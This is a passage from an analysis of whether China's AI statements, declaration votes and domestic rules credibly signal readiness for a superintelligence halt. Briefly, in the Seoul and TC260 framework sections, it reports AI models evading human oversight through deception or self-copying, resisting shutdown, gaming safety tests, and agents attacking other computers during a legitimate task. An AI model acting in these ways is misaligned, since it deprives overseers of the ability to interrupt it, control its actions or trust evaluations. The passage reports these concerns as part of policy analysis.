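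A government that means what it says loses nothing by tying its hands, because it never faces the penalty for breaking its word, but it bears sunk costs whatever it does later. China would tie its hands by publicly promising to stop at a certain ceiling if America did too, whereas closing a large data centre first would sink costs.

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies these ideas to AI. Its examples of tying hands are public policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test models, and its examples of sunk costs include licensing rules and expensive testing facilities. The paper also adds instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs are incurred later, as with continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the chips in data centres. Reducible costs, such as investment in AI models that are easier to interpret, are incurred at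 the start but can be partly recovered.

By CSET's definition, a statement alone can be a costly signal, but only if the sender would suffer political, reputational or financial harm for backing down. Whether China's statements qualify depends on whether anyone would penalize Beijing for doing so. CSET also warns that companies do much of the work in AI and may want different things from their governments. Beijing could keep a promise about frontier research only to the extent that it controls the laboratories.

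Superintelligence makes all these signals less reliable because a state could gain so much by cheating. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty for breaking that promise works only if it exceeds what an aggressive government would gain by breaking it. Sunk costs are even less convincing in the paper's analysis. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from being left alone until it is dominant, so it would willingly accept the same losses to look restrained. China would have the same incentive if it planned to break out of a halt at the right moment.

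The lack of costly signals does not prove bad faith, though. Yoder points out that most ways of reassuring a rival leave even honest states more exposed, as a cap on China's own laboratories would if American ones carried on. A public offer to cap both countries equally would be much less risky, since it would bind China only if the United States accepted, but Beijing has not made one.

### Do Chinese citizens punish empty words?

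Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, so it isn't obvious that their own public would punish them for breaking a commitment. Researchers have tested this with survey experiments, in which groups of people read different versions of a scenario and then judge the government.

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other selectively reminded respondents of recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, so an authoritarian government can face something like audience costs. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that turned out to be empty. Approval also rose when propaganda presented restraint now as the way to success later.

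Li and Chen (2018) found a similar penalty among 5,375 Chinese adults. Respondents expressed substantial disapproval of the government for both empty threats and empty commitments because they worried about China's international reputation. Li and Chen also found that citizens have several ways to express that disapproval.

These results support the credibility of China's AI statements less than they first appear to. The penalty in Weiss and Dafoe's experiments followed explicit threats, while China's statements on AI are mostly as vague as the bluster that respondents liked. The statements are also assurances to foreigners, and citizens who are angry when their government backs down from a threat against a rival may be pleased when it drops a promise to one. Yoder reports that audience costs are weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent, and that two experiments that had found such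 costs for assurances failed to replicate. Patell and Guest cite a later experiment, by Takei in 2025, that found them. The evidence is unsettled, and none of these experiments was about AI.

Beijing can also signal by what it lets its citizens do. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that protests are risky for an authoritarian government and damaging to repress, so foreigners can learn from its choice to allow or stifle them. Allowing a mass campaign against superintelligence would make it harder for the Chinese government to go back on a halt, whereas a newspaper interview with a cautious scientist creates no such pressure.

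Foreign governments could punish China for breaking a promise, but few of the countries most committed to its AI diplomacy would object if it abandoned a limit, because they want more AI from it.

### What a reversal would cost

The same test can be applied to each kind of statement by asking what Beijing would lose if it went back on it.

| Statement | What a reversal would involve | Likely loss to Beijing |
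|---|---|---|
| AI carries grave risks | Officials stop mentioning them | Almost nothing |
| China is ready to discuss strong rules | China stalls or blocks agreement | Some standing at the UN |
| AI must stay under human control | China builds systems that it may not be able to control | Little, unless outsiders could prove it |
| Leading companies should be prudent in research | Chinese companies speed up | Nothing, since no pace is clearly imprudent |
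| Party officials must prevent loss of control | Leaders issue new instructions | Some confusion and wasted effort |
| Developing countries have a right to AI | China restricts their access | Partners, users and influence in WAICO |
| China will stop if America does | China refuses or cheats | A great deal, but Beijing has not said this |

Beijing would lose more by reversing its promises of access to AI than by reversing its other promises on AI, and the promises of access make a halt harder. Yoder considers building and funding institutions a more credible signal than joining them. China has built and funded WAICO, so by his standard it has sent a fairly credible signal about spreading AI, but it has sent no comparable signal about limiting AI.

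Ding's remarks at Davos, for example, would be easy to reverse. MIRI quotes him as saying that China stood ready "to actively participate" in discussing robust rules. China could keep that promise by attending the discussions, even if it rejected every rule proposed there. MIRI traces such signals back to at least 2017. A long record is a little more embarrassing to abandon than one speech, but China can continue this one indefinitely without accepting a limit.

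### When free words still inform

In Crawford and Sobel's model, cheap talk carries no information only when the two sides' interests are far apart. Messages can carry more information as their preferences become more similar. China and the United States disagree about Taiwan, trade and the world order, as NIPP stresses, but neither would gain from an AI that nobody could stop. What matters here is how far their interests differ on that subject, and the difference could be much smaller than their general rivalry suggests.

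Even if both governments fear disaster, the bias remains, because each could still prefer that the other do most of the slowing down. Beijing's non-binding statements are therefore more believable when they describe a danger than when they describe what China would give up to avoid it. That is a reason to take the warnings about loss of control seriously, but the statements are only weak evidence that China would accept a halt.

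A statement can also be credible because the listener's response would leave a dishonest speaker worse off. Yoder describes a bargaining model by Trager in which a state says honestly which of two issues it cares about more, because claiming to care equally about both would reduce its chance of winning the one it values. Beijing could do something similar by offering to give way on another dispute in return for an equal cap on AI for both countries. Washington could also test China's general statements by answering them with a concrete proposal, which Beijing would then have to accept, amend or refuse.

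Another answer to the sceptics is that Chinese leaders also speak to their own officials. When Xi tells officials what to worry about, he wants them to act on it, and misleading them would defeat the purpose. His words can affect which projects receive money and which officials win promotion. In the model's terms, the bias between Xi and an obedient official is small, so his message can be more precise. The *Qiushi* article of 16 November 2026, which warned of an intelligence explosion, also had a domestic audience, since the journal's main readers are in the Party. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as ends of a continuum, and an instruction to one's own officials lies somewhere between them.

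This is the best of the answers, and it makes it unlikely that the fears are wholly invented. But the published instructions to officials mostly favour development. As Lawfare recounts, a 2017 state plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. An official who read all these messages together would conclude that he should promote AI and avoid accidents, but would find nothing about preparing for a halt. Domestic rules that placed real burdens on Chinese developers would be better evidence than either kind of speech.

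China has created at least one institution for safety, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. That takes more effort than writing a sentence in a communiqué. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the association has brought together leading experts but faces obstacles to turning ambition into influence. Creating an association with little power over laboratories commits China to fairly little, so it is also weak evidence that China would accept binding limits.

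### American words under the same test

Chinese readers can make the same argument about American statements. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. They also consider private diplomatic assurances cheap talk, though they say consistent statements over time still shift a rival's beliefs somewhat.

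American calls for a slowdown have the same weakness. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. A promise to slow down once the lead is big enough commits nobody if the required lead can keep growing. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), described Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" as "incredibly hollow".

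Those calls came from companies, so they are not evidence of what the American government would sign. But they do show that China is not alone in setting vague conditions. An American who dismisses China's statements as easy to make and self-interested has to accept the same argument from a Chinese official about American statements, and neither learns whether the other side would accept a fair agreement.

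Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each government would rely on what it could check. Beijing's speeches would still matter before a pact, when Washington has to decide whether a serious offer is worth making. That decision takes much less confidence than relying on China to keep its word.

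## Which international AI declarations China has signed and declined

China's decisions to join or decline international declarations are slightly better evidence of what it would accept than its own statements are, because other governments help write the declarations and China can refuse to join. In 2023 it joined a warning about catastrophic harm from AI, but half a year later it stayed out of a more detailed one. It has backed UN talks on military AI but has twice declined to endorse principles for military use.

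### The record since 2023

Saying that a government "signed" a declaration can mean several things. At a summit, governments usually endorse a text and the host publishes a list of their names. In the UN General Assembly, a state can co-sponsor a resolution, vote for or against it, or abstain. If no state asks for a vote, the Assembly adopts the text by consensus, which means only that no state objected.

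None of the ten texts in the table is legally binding. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of summits.

| Text | Led or hosted by | Field | On extreme risk | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | Netherlands | Military | General military risks | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | Civil | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Endorsed | Endorsed |
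| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | Civil | General dangers | Co-sponsored | Led |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Civil | Nothing specific | Absent | Endorsed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Civil | Help with weapons, evasion of human oversight | Present but did not join | Endorsed |
| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | Civil | General dangers | Led | Supported |
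| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | South Korea | Military | General military risks | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | UN members | Military | General challenges | Almost certainly in favour | Against |
| UN resolution 80/23 on nuclear command, December 2025 | Mexico | Military | Reduced human control of nuclear systems | Abstained | Against |
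| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Spain | Military | General military risks | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

In 2024 China and the United States supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support* counts China among the 123 co-sponsors of the American-led resolution. The General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). Three months later the Assembly unanimously adopted the Chinese resolution, which urged a "free, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment for AI. Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* describes this as a diplomatic win for Beijing.

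The official text of the ministers' statement in Seoul, in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists 27 countries and the European Union, but not China. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported the same day that China attended the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreement. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* (2024) says Chinese representatives signed the statement, but the official list is better evidence. Brazil and Ireland, which had both joined at Bletchley, are also missing from the list, so a country's absence is not necessarily a protest.

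Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report, describes both the 2023 and 2024 REAIM summits on military AI as "excluding China". That is right for 2024, but China is generally counted among the endorsers of the 2023 text. China very probably voted for the UN resolution on military AI, as 167 of the 177 voting states did. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names only the states that voted against or abstained, and China is not among them. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, had already expressed "broad support" for such a resolution in July 2024, according to Qatar Tribune's *United Nations adopts China-proposed resolution on closing gap in AI access*.

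Six other texts belong to the record, although the account of them here follows common knowledge rather than official lists, so they should carry less weight:

- China signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused.
- Both China and the United States reportedly endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026.
- UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, by consensus in September 2024.
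- They also adopted the resolution creating the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI by consensus, in August 2025.
- China has not endorsed the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023.
- The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding text among the sixteen. The United States signed it under President Biden. China took no part in the drafting and has not joined.

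The newest text, a Russian draft on AI governance, is still unfinished. A UN committee approved it in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though the Russian newspaper Kommersant gives 42 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored the draft with Russia, but China did not. It is unclear how China voted, so the draft can't yet help explain its choices.

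### From Bletchley to Seoul

The strongest wording on risk that China has accepted is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The participating governments agreed that substantial risks might arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional".

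The Bletchley Declaration went further than the initiative China had released two weeks earlier, which did not describe how people might lose control of AI. Chinese officials therefore approved a stronger warning from other governments than China had written itself. This makes the declaration better evidence that Beijing takes loss of control seriously than most of the speeches are.

The same governments promised very little in the Bletchley Declaration. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and each could set its own policy according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for dangerous capabilities but required nothing of them. On the ladder from acknowledging risk to a verified halt, the declaration covers the first three steps but not a binding limit.

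The ministers in Seoul were more specific. They described models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying and adapting themselves without permission. They recognised a role for governments in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models developed on their territory. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe, and aimed to prepare proposals before the next summit in France.

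A ceiling on AI would need a threshold of this kind. The ministers did not promise to stop a company that crossed one. They counted the risk as severe only "absent appropriate mitigations", so a developer with good enough safeguards could continue. Even so, of all the texts in the table, this statement does the most to prepare for a limit on development, and China did not join it.

It isn't clear why China didn't sign. Thresholds and outside evaluations might have led to awkward questions about Chinese models. But the circumstances differed too. Leaders from ten countries and the European Union had met the day before with no Chinese official present, and had promised in their declaration to protect "democratic values". The ministers also planned to share test data through their AI safety institutes, and China did not launch its closest equivalent until February 2025.

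Human-rights language is a less likely reason. The ministers' statement refers to human rights, but so do the Bletchley Declaration and the American-led UN resolution, and China accepted both.

Which of these explanations is right matters for a halt. If Beijing objected to thresholds, it would object more strongly to a ceiling. If it objected to joining an agreement that others had largely settled, a treaty it helped negotiate from the start would avoid that objection.

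### Military AI

The REAIM summits began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The latest text, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), begins with the benefits of military AI, including better protection of civilians, and then turns to the risks. Dawn describes twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, robust testing, and training for personnel. Governments would share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security". Most armed forces could endorse all of this without changing any weapons programme.

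China declined anyway, as did the United States. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the principles on the day, though the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that tension between Washington and its European allies made some countries hesitate, but that could hardly explain China's choice. The endorsers were also not all Western allies. The Spanish list includes Pakistan, Kenya, Senegal and Georgia, which all signed WAICO's founding agreement too.

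At the UN, China's position on military AI depends on the request. The resolution that it probably supported in December 2025 arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss opportunities, challenges and possible norms. On the same day it abstained on resolution 80/23, which deals with AI in nuclear command, control and communications. These are the systems that armed forces use to detect an attack, plan a response and transmit orders. (China also abstained that day on a resolution about autonomous weapons.)

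Mexico proposed the nuclear resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demands human control and oversight of these systems and urges the nuclear powers to publish national policies that affirm the principle. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. China was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did not vote against it.

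China abstained even though Xi had agreed with President Biden a year earlier that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution goes further than that agreement. It would also apply human oversight to warning and communications systems, and its request for published policies would mean disclosing something about those systems. The text is also partly about disarmament. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons "the only absolute guarantee" against their use.

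The vote suggests that China can accept a narrow principle in talks with one rival while avoiding a broader demand from states without nuclear weapons. It doesn't show that Beijing wants machines to launch missiles. Inspectors checking a halt would need to see far more than a published policy.

### The reasons Beijing has given

RSIS reports that China's reasoning on the nuclear resolution was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, but those powers gave different reasons. Russia thought it was too early for the General Assembly to take up the subject because the nuclear powers had not yet discussed it among themselves. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. RSIS does not specify whether China shared Russia's objection to the forum or the Western objection to the substance.

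China's general policy is the closest guide to its refusals at Seoul and the later REAIM summits, so the reason for any particular refusal can only be inferred. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) called for an international agreement on AI ethics "on the basis of wide participation" and opposed "exclusive groups". In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" to keep its technological dominance. He wanted the UN to play the central coordinating role.

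Chinese diplomats raised this objection before the Seoul summit, so they did not invent it afterwards to excuse a refusal. It applies rather well to the leaders' session in Seoul, less well to A Coruña, since 85 countries attended, and not at all to the nuclear resolution, because every UN member could vote on it.

In October 2025 the Chinese Foreign Ministry told the UN that military AI posed "huge risks" and that countries should show restraint in developing it. Within four months China had abstained on one text about those risks and declined another. Given the ministry's statement, indifference to military AI is not a good explanation for these decisions.

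Chinese officials have also gone further on civil AI in speeches than in joint texts. In his 2023 remarks, Zhang said leading technology companies should avoid "developing or using risky technologies" that might have serious negative consequences. That is closer to a limit on development than anything in the declarations China has joined. If Beijing wanted other governments to take up the idea, it could have proposed a similar sentence for the UN resolution it led a year later, which was mainly about access to AI.

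### Four explanations of the pattern

China might be avoiding binding texts, limits on military AI, or forums led by the United States and its allies, or it might sign only texts that require no sacrifice from it. The next table compares these explanations with the nine texts on which China had a choice, leaving out the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

| Explanation | Choices that fit | Choices that do not |
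|---|---|---|
| China avoids binding texts | The texts it joined | Seoul ministers, REAIM 2024 and 2026, resolution 80/23 |
| China avoids limits on military AI | REAIM 2024 and 2026, resolution 80/23 | REAIM 2023, Seoul ministers |
| China avoids forums led by the United States or its allies | Seoul ministers, REAIM 2024 and 2026 | REAIM 2023, Bletchley, resolutions 78/265 and 80/23 |
| China signs only what costs nothing | The texts it joined | None |

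The four texts that China held back from were all voluntary, so a reluctance to be bound can't explain why it did so. China's absence from the Council of Europe's binding convention could reflect such reluctance, but it could equally reflect a dislike of Western-led forums, and China had no part in the negotiations. China proposed and signed the WAICO agreement, which is a binding treaty but doesn't limit anyone's AI. None of these texts offered China a binding limit on AI, so although Beijing may well dislike such limits, the record can't show it.

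Reluctance to accept military limits is a better explanation, since three of the four cases are military. It is also consistent with China's support for the talks in Geneva, which restrict nothing. But it doesn't explain the ministers' statement in Seoul, or why China endorsed the first REAIM text. If this explanation is right, a halt would be harder to agree on, because it would have to cover military laboratories.

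The third explanation, that China avoids American leadership and exclusive clubs, fails in its simple form. China endorsed declarations at summits hosted by American allies, including Britain (Bletchley), the Netherlands (the first REAIM summit) and France (Paris), and it co-sponsored an American-led resolution. The nuclear resolution is the most useful case because Mexico led it at the UN and the United States voted against it. China could have voted in favour if American leadership and exclusive clubs had been its only objections.

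The weaker claim that Beijing prefers the UN but makes exceptions still holds, since Zhang's remarks and the 2023 initiative indicate that preference. But the preference concerns where China would like to negotiate, and is little evidence of what it would accept there.

No case contradicts the last explanation, that China signs *only* texts that require it to give up nothing, but this is weak support because no text in the table would have required it to give up much. The explanation also can't be used to predict which texts China will refuse. A stronger claim, that China signs *every* text that requires it to give up nothing, is probably false. China did not endorse the principles in A Coruña, although doing so would have required it to give up hardly any money or military power. Small political drawbacks, such as having to answer questions about its oversight of military AI, may have been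 enough to deter it.

In three pairs of texts, China also supported the one expressing general concern but not the more specific one. It joined the general warning at Bletchley but not the thresholds in Seoul. It endorsed a "call to action" on military AI but not the "blueprint" that followed, and it backed talks on military AI but not a demand about nuclear systems. This would be a worrying sign for a ceiling, which has to be specific to work.

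This fifth explanation was drawn from the same few choices it is meant to explain, so its fit proves little. The texts in each pair also differ in other ways. A new case would be a better test. Resolution 80/23 put nuclear command on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. A Chinese vote for a text that still included a request for published policies would count against the explanation, as would a Chinese endorsement of capability thresholds.

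China's support for several texts doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. China wrote resolution 78/311 itself, and all governments accepted the Global Digital Compact and the creation of the UN panel. Each explanation predicts most of China's "yes" votes, so a long list of them would add little.

### What a signature proves

When a government endorses a voluntary text, it shows that its officials read the wording and found it acceptable. Others can then quote the text back to that government. China's endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration, for example, makes it harder for Beijing to dismiss catastrophic risk from AI as a Western invention. But an endorsement doesn't oblige a government to comply or give outsiders a way to check what it does.

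Signing a declaration is also a poor guide to what a country will do later, as the American record shows. The United States joined all seven of the 2023 and 2024 texts in the first table. China joined four of them and was absent from the meeting that produced another. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has rejected all three later texts in the table, while China has probably supported one, abstained on one and declined one.

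The change went beyond military details. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation, objecting to a resolution that arranged informal talks, feared a "global governance regime" with centralised control over AI. A reader in 2024 who took America's signatures as evidence of lasting support for international governance would have been wrong within two years. China has had the same leader throughout, so a sudden reversal may be less likely there, but nothing it has endorsed would prevent one.

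A state's refusal to endorse a text can reveal more than an endorsement. RSIS infers from the nuclear powers' votes that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations that states want to avoid. Those powers would have had little reason to oppose a completely empty text. By the same reasoning, endorsing the Bletchley Declaration committed China to slightly more than a speech would have, because China accepted an expectation that others can hold it to.

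The refusals also bear on whether China would accept limits if the United States did. The United States withheld support in A Coruña and in the nuclear vote too, so China's choices there are consistent with a refusal to go first. But the United States had joined the ministers' statement in Seoul and the 2024 REAIM blueprint, and China still stayed out. Those two cases are only modest evidence against conditional willingness, because neither text gave Beijing any assurance that the United States would do what it had endorsed, whereas a treaty with inspections would.

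## Whether China's rules at home match its statements abroad

A government that regulates its own companies can lose investment and fall behind in a technological race, so China's domestic rules are closer to a costly signal than anything it has said or endorsed abroad. If its leaders fear losing control of AI, they should be willing to make some sacrifice to prevent it, and they can begin without Washington's agreement.

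### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials describe loss of control most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards body TC260 has updated every September since 2024. TC260, which works under the guidance of the internet regulator, presented the first version as a way to carry out the 2023 global initiative (*AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses these updates to keep its influence over AI policy, so the framework probably has more weight than a technical committee alone could give it.

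The warnings have become less hypothetical with each version. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which relays Reuters, reports that in 2024 the drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In 2025 they added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede these behaviors, and they made "preventing loss of control" part of a governance principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website connected that principle to threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer noticed growing concern in the 2025 version about abuse of open-source models.

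Version 3.0, dated 14 September 2026, treats part of the problem as already present. It concludes from reports of models resisting shutdown and gaming their tests that people may not be able to interrupt such systems or rely on safety evaluations of them (TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, 2026). It also describes AI agents that start attacking other computers while pursuing a legitimate task. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed by the state broadcaster, attributed the new emphasis to agents, whose actions online can now have effects in the physical world (杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

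The same document makes promoting AI innovation its "first priority" (第一要务). It calls for tolerance toward research and for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision with some room for error. It also calls for timely action against risks to human survival and for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk. Such research is useful, but it doesn't restrict developers until someone writes the norms and makes them binding.

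Version 3.0 also lists foreign export controls among AI's "inherent" safety risks because they can cut off chips and software. They appear in the same chapter as hallucinations and poisoned training data. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, considers this the most notable clause in the framework. Under this clause, China could reduce one of the official "safety" risks by obtaining more computing power, the opposite of what a ceiling would require.

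Under version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, companies are supposed to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on China National Radio's website (央广网). The framework grades risks by a system's use, intelligence and scale, with five grades by OhmyNews's count, and matches the controls to the grade. Each agent gets an identity and as few permissions as possible, a human approves its high-risk actions, and the operator revokes its credentials when the agent is taken out of service. None of the framework's principles sets a level of capability or computing power at which a developer should stop.

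The framework is guidance, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law. Wen pointed out that regulators can still use it to assess the companies they supervise. Over time, officials can also turn recommendations into national standards and then into rules for particular industries. But the framework does not give regulators a complete way to assess companies. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's own data and technology centre, told the state broadcaster that China urgently needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails.

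### Measures with legal force

China's most important binding measure is still its interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", use lawful sources of training data, and undergo a security assessment if their service could sway public opinion. The rules put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. Outlook India reports that these companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the regulator finished writing the rules and American companies were rapidly winning users.

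The delay applied to launches, though, and the laboratories could keep training models. The rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover a company that trained a far more powerful model and used it only internally. The provisions on training data do apply during development, but they don't regulate how capable a model becomes.

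Later measures have the same gap. The amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI that commits the state to support algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It creates no duty for a developer to stop anything. The 2025 national emergency plan, which Brian Tse cited as evidence of seriousness, prepares agencies to respond to incidents. That would matter a great deal in a crisis, but the plan gives no one the job of deciding whether a dangerous training run should start.

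The 2026 rules on human-like AI services cover companion chatbots and similar products. In the December 2025 draft, the regulator proposed that providers watch for emotional dependence, have a person take over when a user threatened suicide, and protect children. These harms are serious and, unlike the concerns behind most Chinese content rules, have little to do with politics, but they are very different from an AI escaping human control.

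AI agents are the main exception. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Outlook India reports that the policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over decisions. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world.

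| Measure | Legal force | Main risks | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, 2024–2026 | Guidance | Nearly all, including loss of control | No |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding | Political content, personal data, social stability | No, but regulators can block a public launch |
| Labelling rules for AI content, 2025 | Binding | Fraud and false content | No |
| Emergency plan, 2025 | Instructs officials | Major incidents, including those involving AI | No |
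| Cybersecurity Law amendments, 2026 | Binding, but the AI article addresses the state | Network security and infrastructure | No |
| Agent policy, May 2026 | Policy with requirements for developers; penalties unclear | Loss of control in use, manipulation, data poisoning | No |
| Rules on human-like services, 2026 | Binding | Emotional dependence, self-harm, harm to children | No |
| Agent safety standard | Mandatory once adopted | Unsafe behaviour by agents | Unclear until the text is final |

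Loss of control appears prominently in the guidance and has begun to appear in policy on agents, but the most clearly binding laws and regulations deal with content and harm to users.

### What the state is speeding up

Chinese policy pushes much harder toward more AI. Under its "AI Plus" programme, the State Council wants penetration of intelligent devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, David Cowhig, a translator of Chinese documents, describes six areas of application, from farming and elderly care to government. One is science, where the programme promotes automated research and development. This covers far more than AI research, but it could hasten the arrival of the self-improving systems that TC260 wants people to watch.

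The Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for full implementation of AI Plus and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a separate national AI fund followed in early 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. These sums will be spent over many years, and local governments and companies add their own money. China has no well-known fund of comparable size for keeping advanced AI under control. Safety research is cheaper than chip factories in any country, so the difference in spending overstates how much less officials care about safety, but it does show which aim they expect to deliver results.

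AI is already very widely used in China. By June 2026, more than 500 million people there had used AI products, and the country's models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published these figures in a warning.

### Chen Yixin's essay

Chen's essay appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the internet regulator. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls it one of the clearest accounts of how China assesses the dangers of AI. As a minister, Chen ranks well below Xi, but he runs the main intelligence and counter-intelligence service and presented his essay as an explanation of Xi's instructions.

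The finance site JRJ reproduces his six risks in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). They are:

1. "Hostile forces" using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours.
2. Stronger cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the examples.
3. Foreign espionage and leaks of Chinese data.
4. Countries with an AI lead using "national security" to keep technology from others.
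5. Damage to social governance, through opaque algorithms, misuse of personal data and laws that lag behind the technology.
6. A transformation of warfare, illustrated by the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

The six risks on the list do not include loss of control. Five come wholly or largely from adversaries, mostly foreign ones, although "hostile forces" in Party language can include domestic critics. The other, fifth on the list, is mainly about the technology and how China governs it. Chen's warning about open-source agents is also that someone else might take over the user's device, not that the agent might act on its own.

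Chen's remedies treat better Chinese AI as part of the defence against foreign AI. He wants firm Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI security, and more monitoring and early warning. He also wants more research on chips and core software, and faster construction of data pools and computing networks, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, also connects Chen's essay to a view that Beijing must move faster in using AI to find weaknesses in its own systems. Dima (2026), in *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*, relays Chan's comment from the Guardian, along with the view of Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, that China approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a humanitarian problem.

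Gao's conclusion may be too broad. A minister of state security's job is to look for foreign enemies, so it is unsurprising that his list includes them. The day after the minister's essay appeared, TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework, which includes loss of control in its principles. The same regulator was behind both publications, so Chinese officials evidently hold several ideas of AI risk at once. The ministry's idea still matters a good deal for a halt, because security officials would presumably have a strong say in whether foreign inspectors could enter Chinese data centres.

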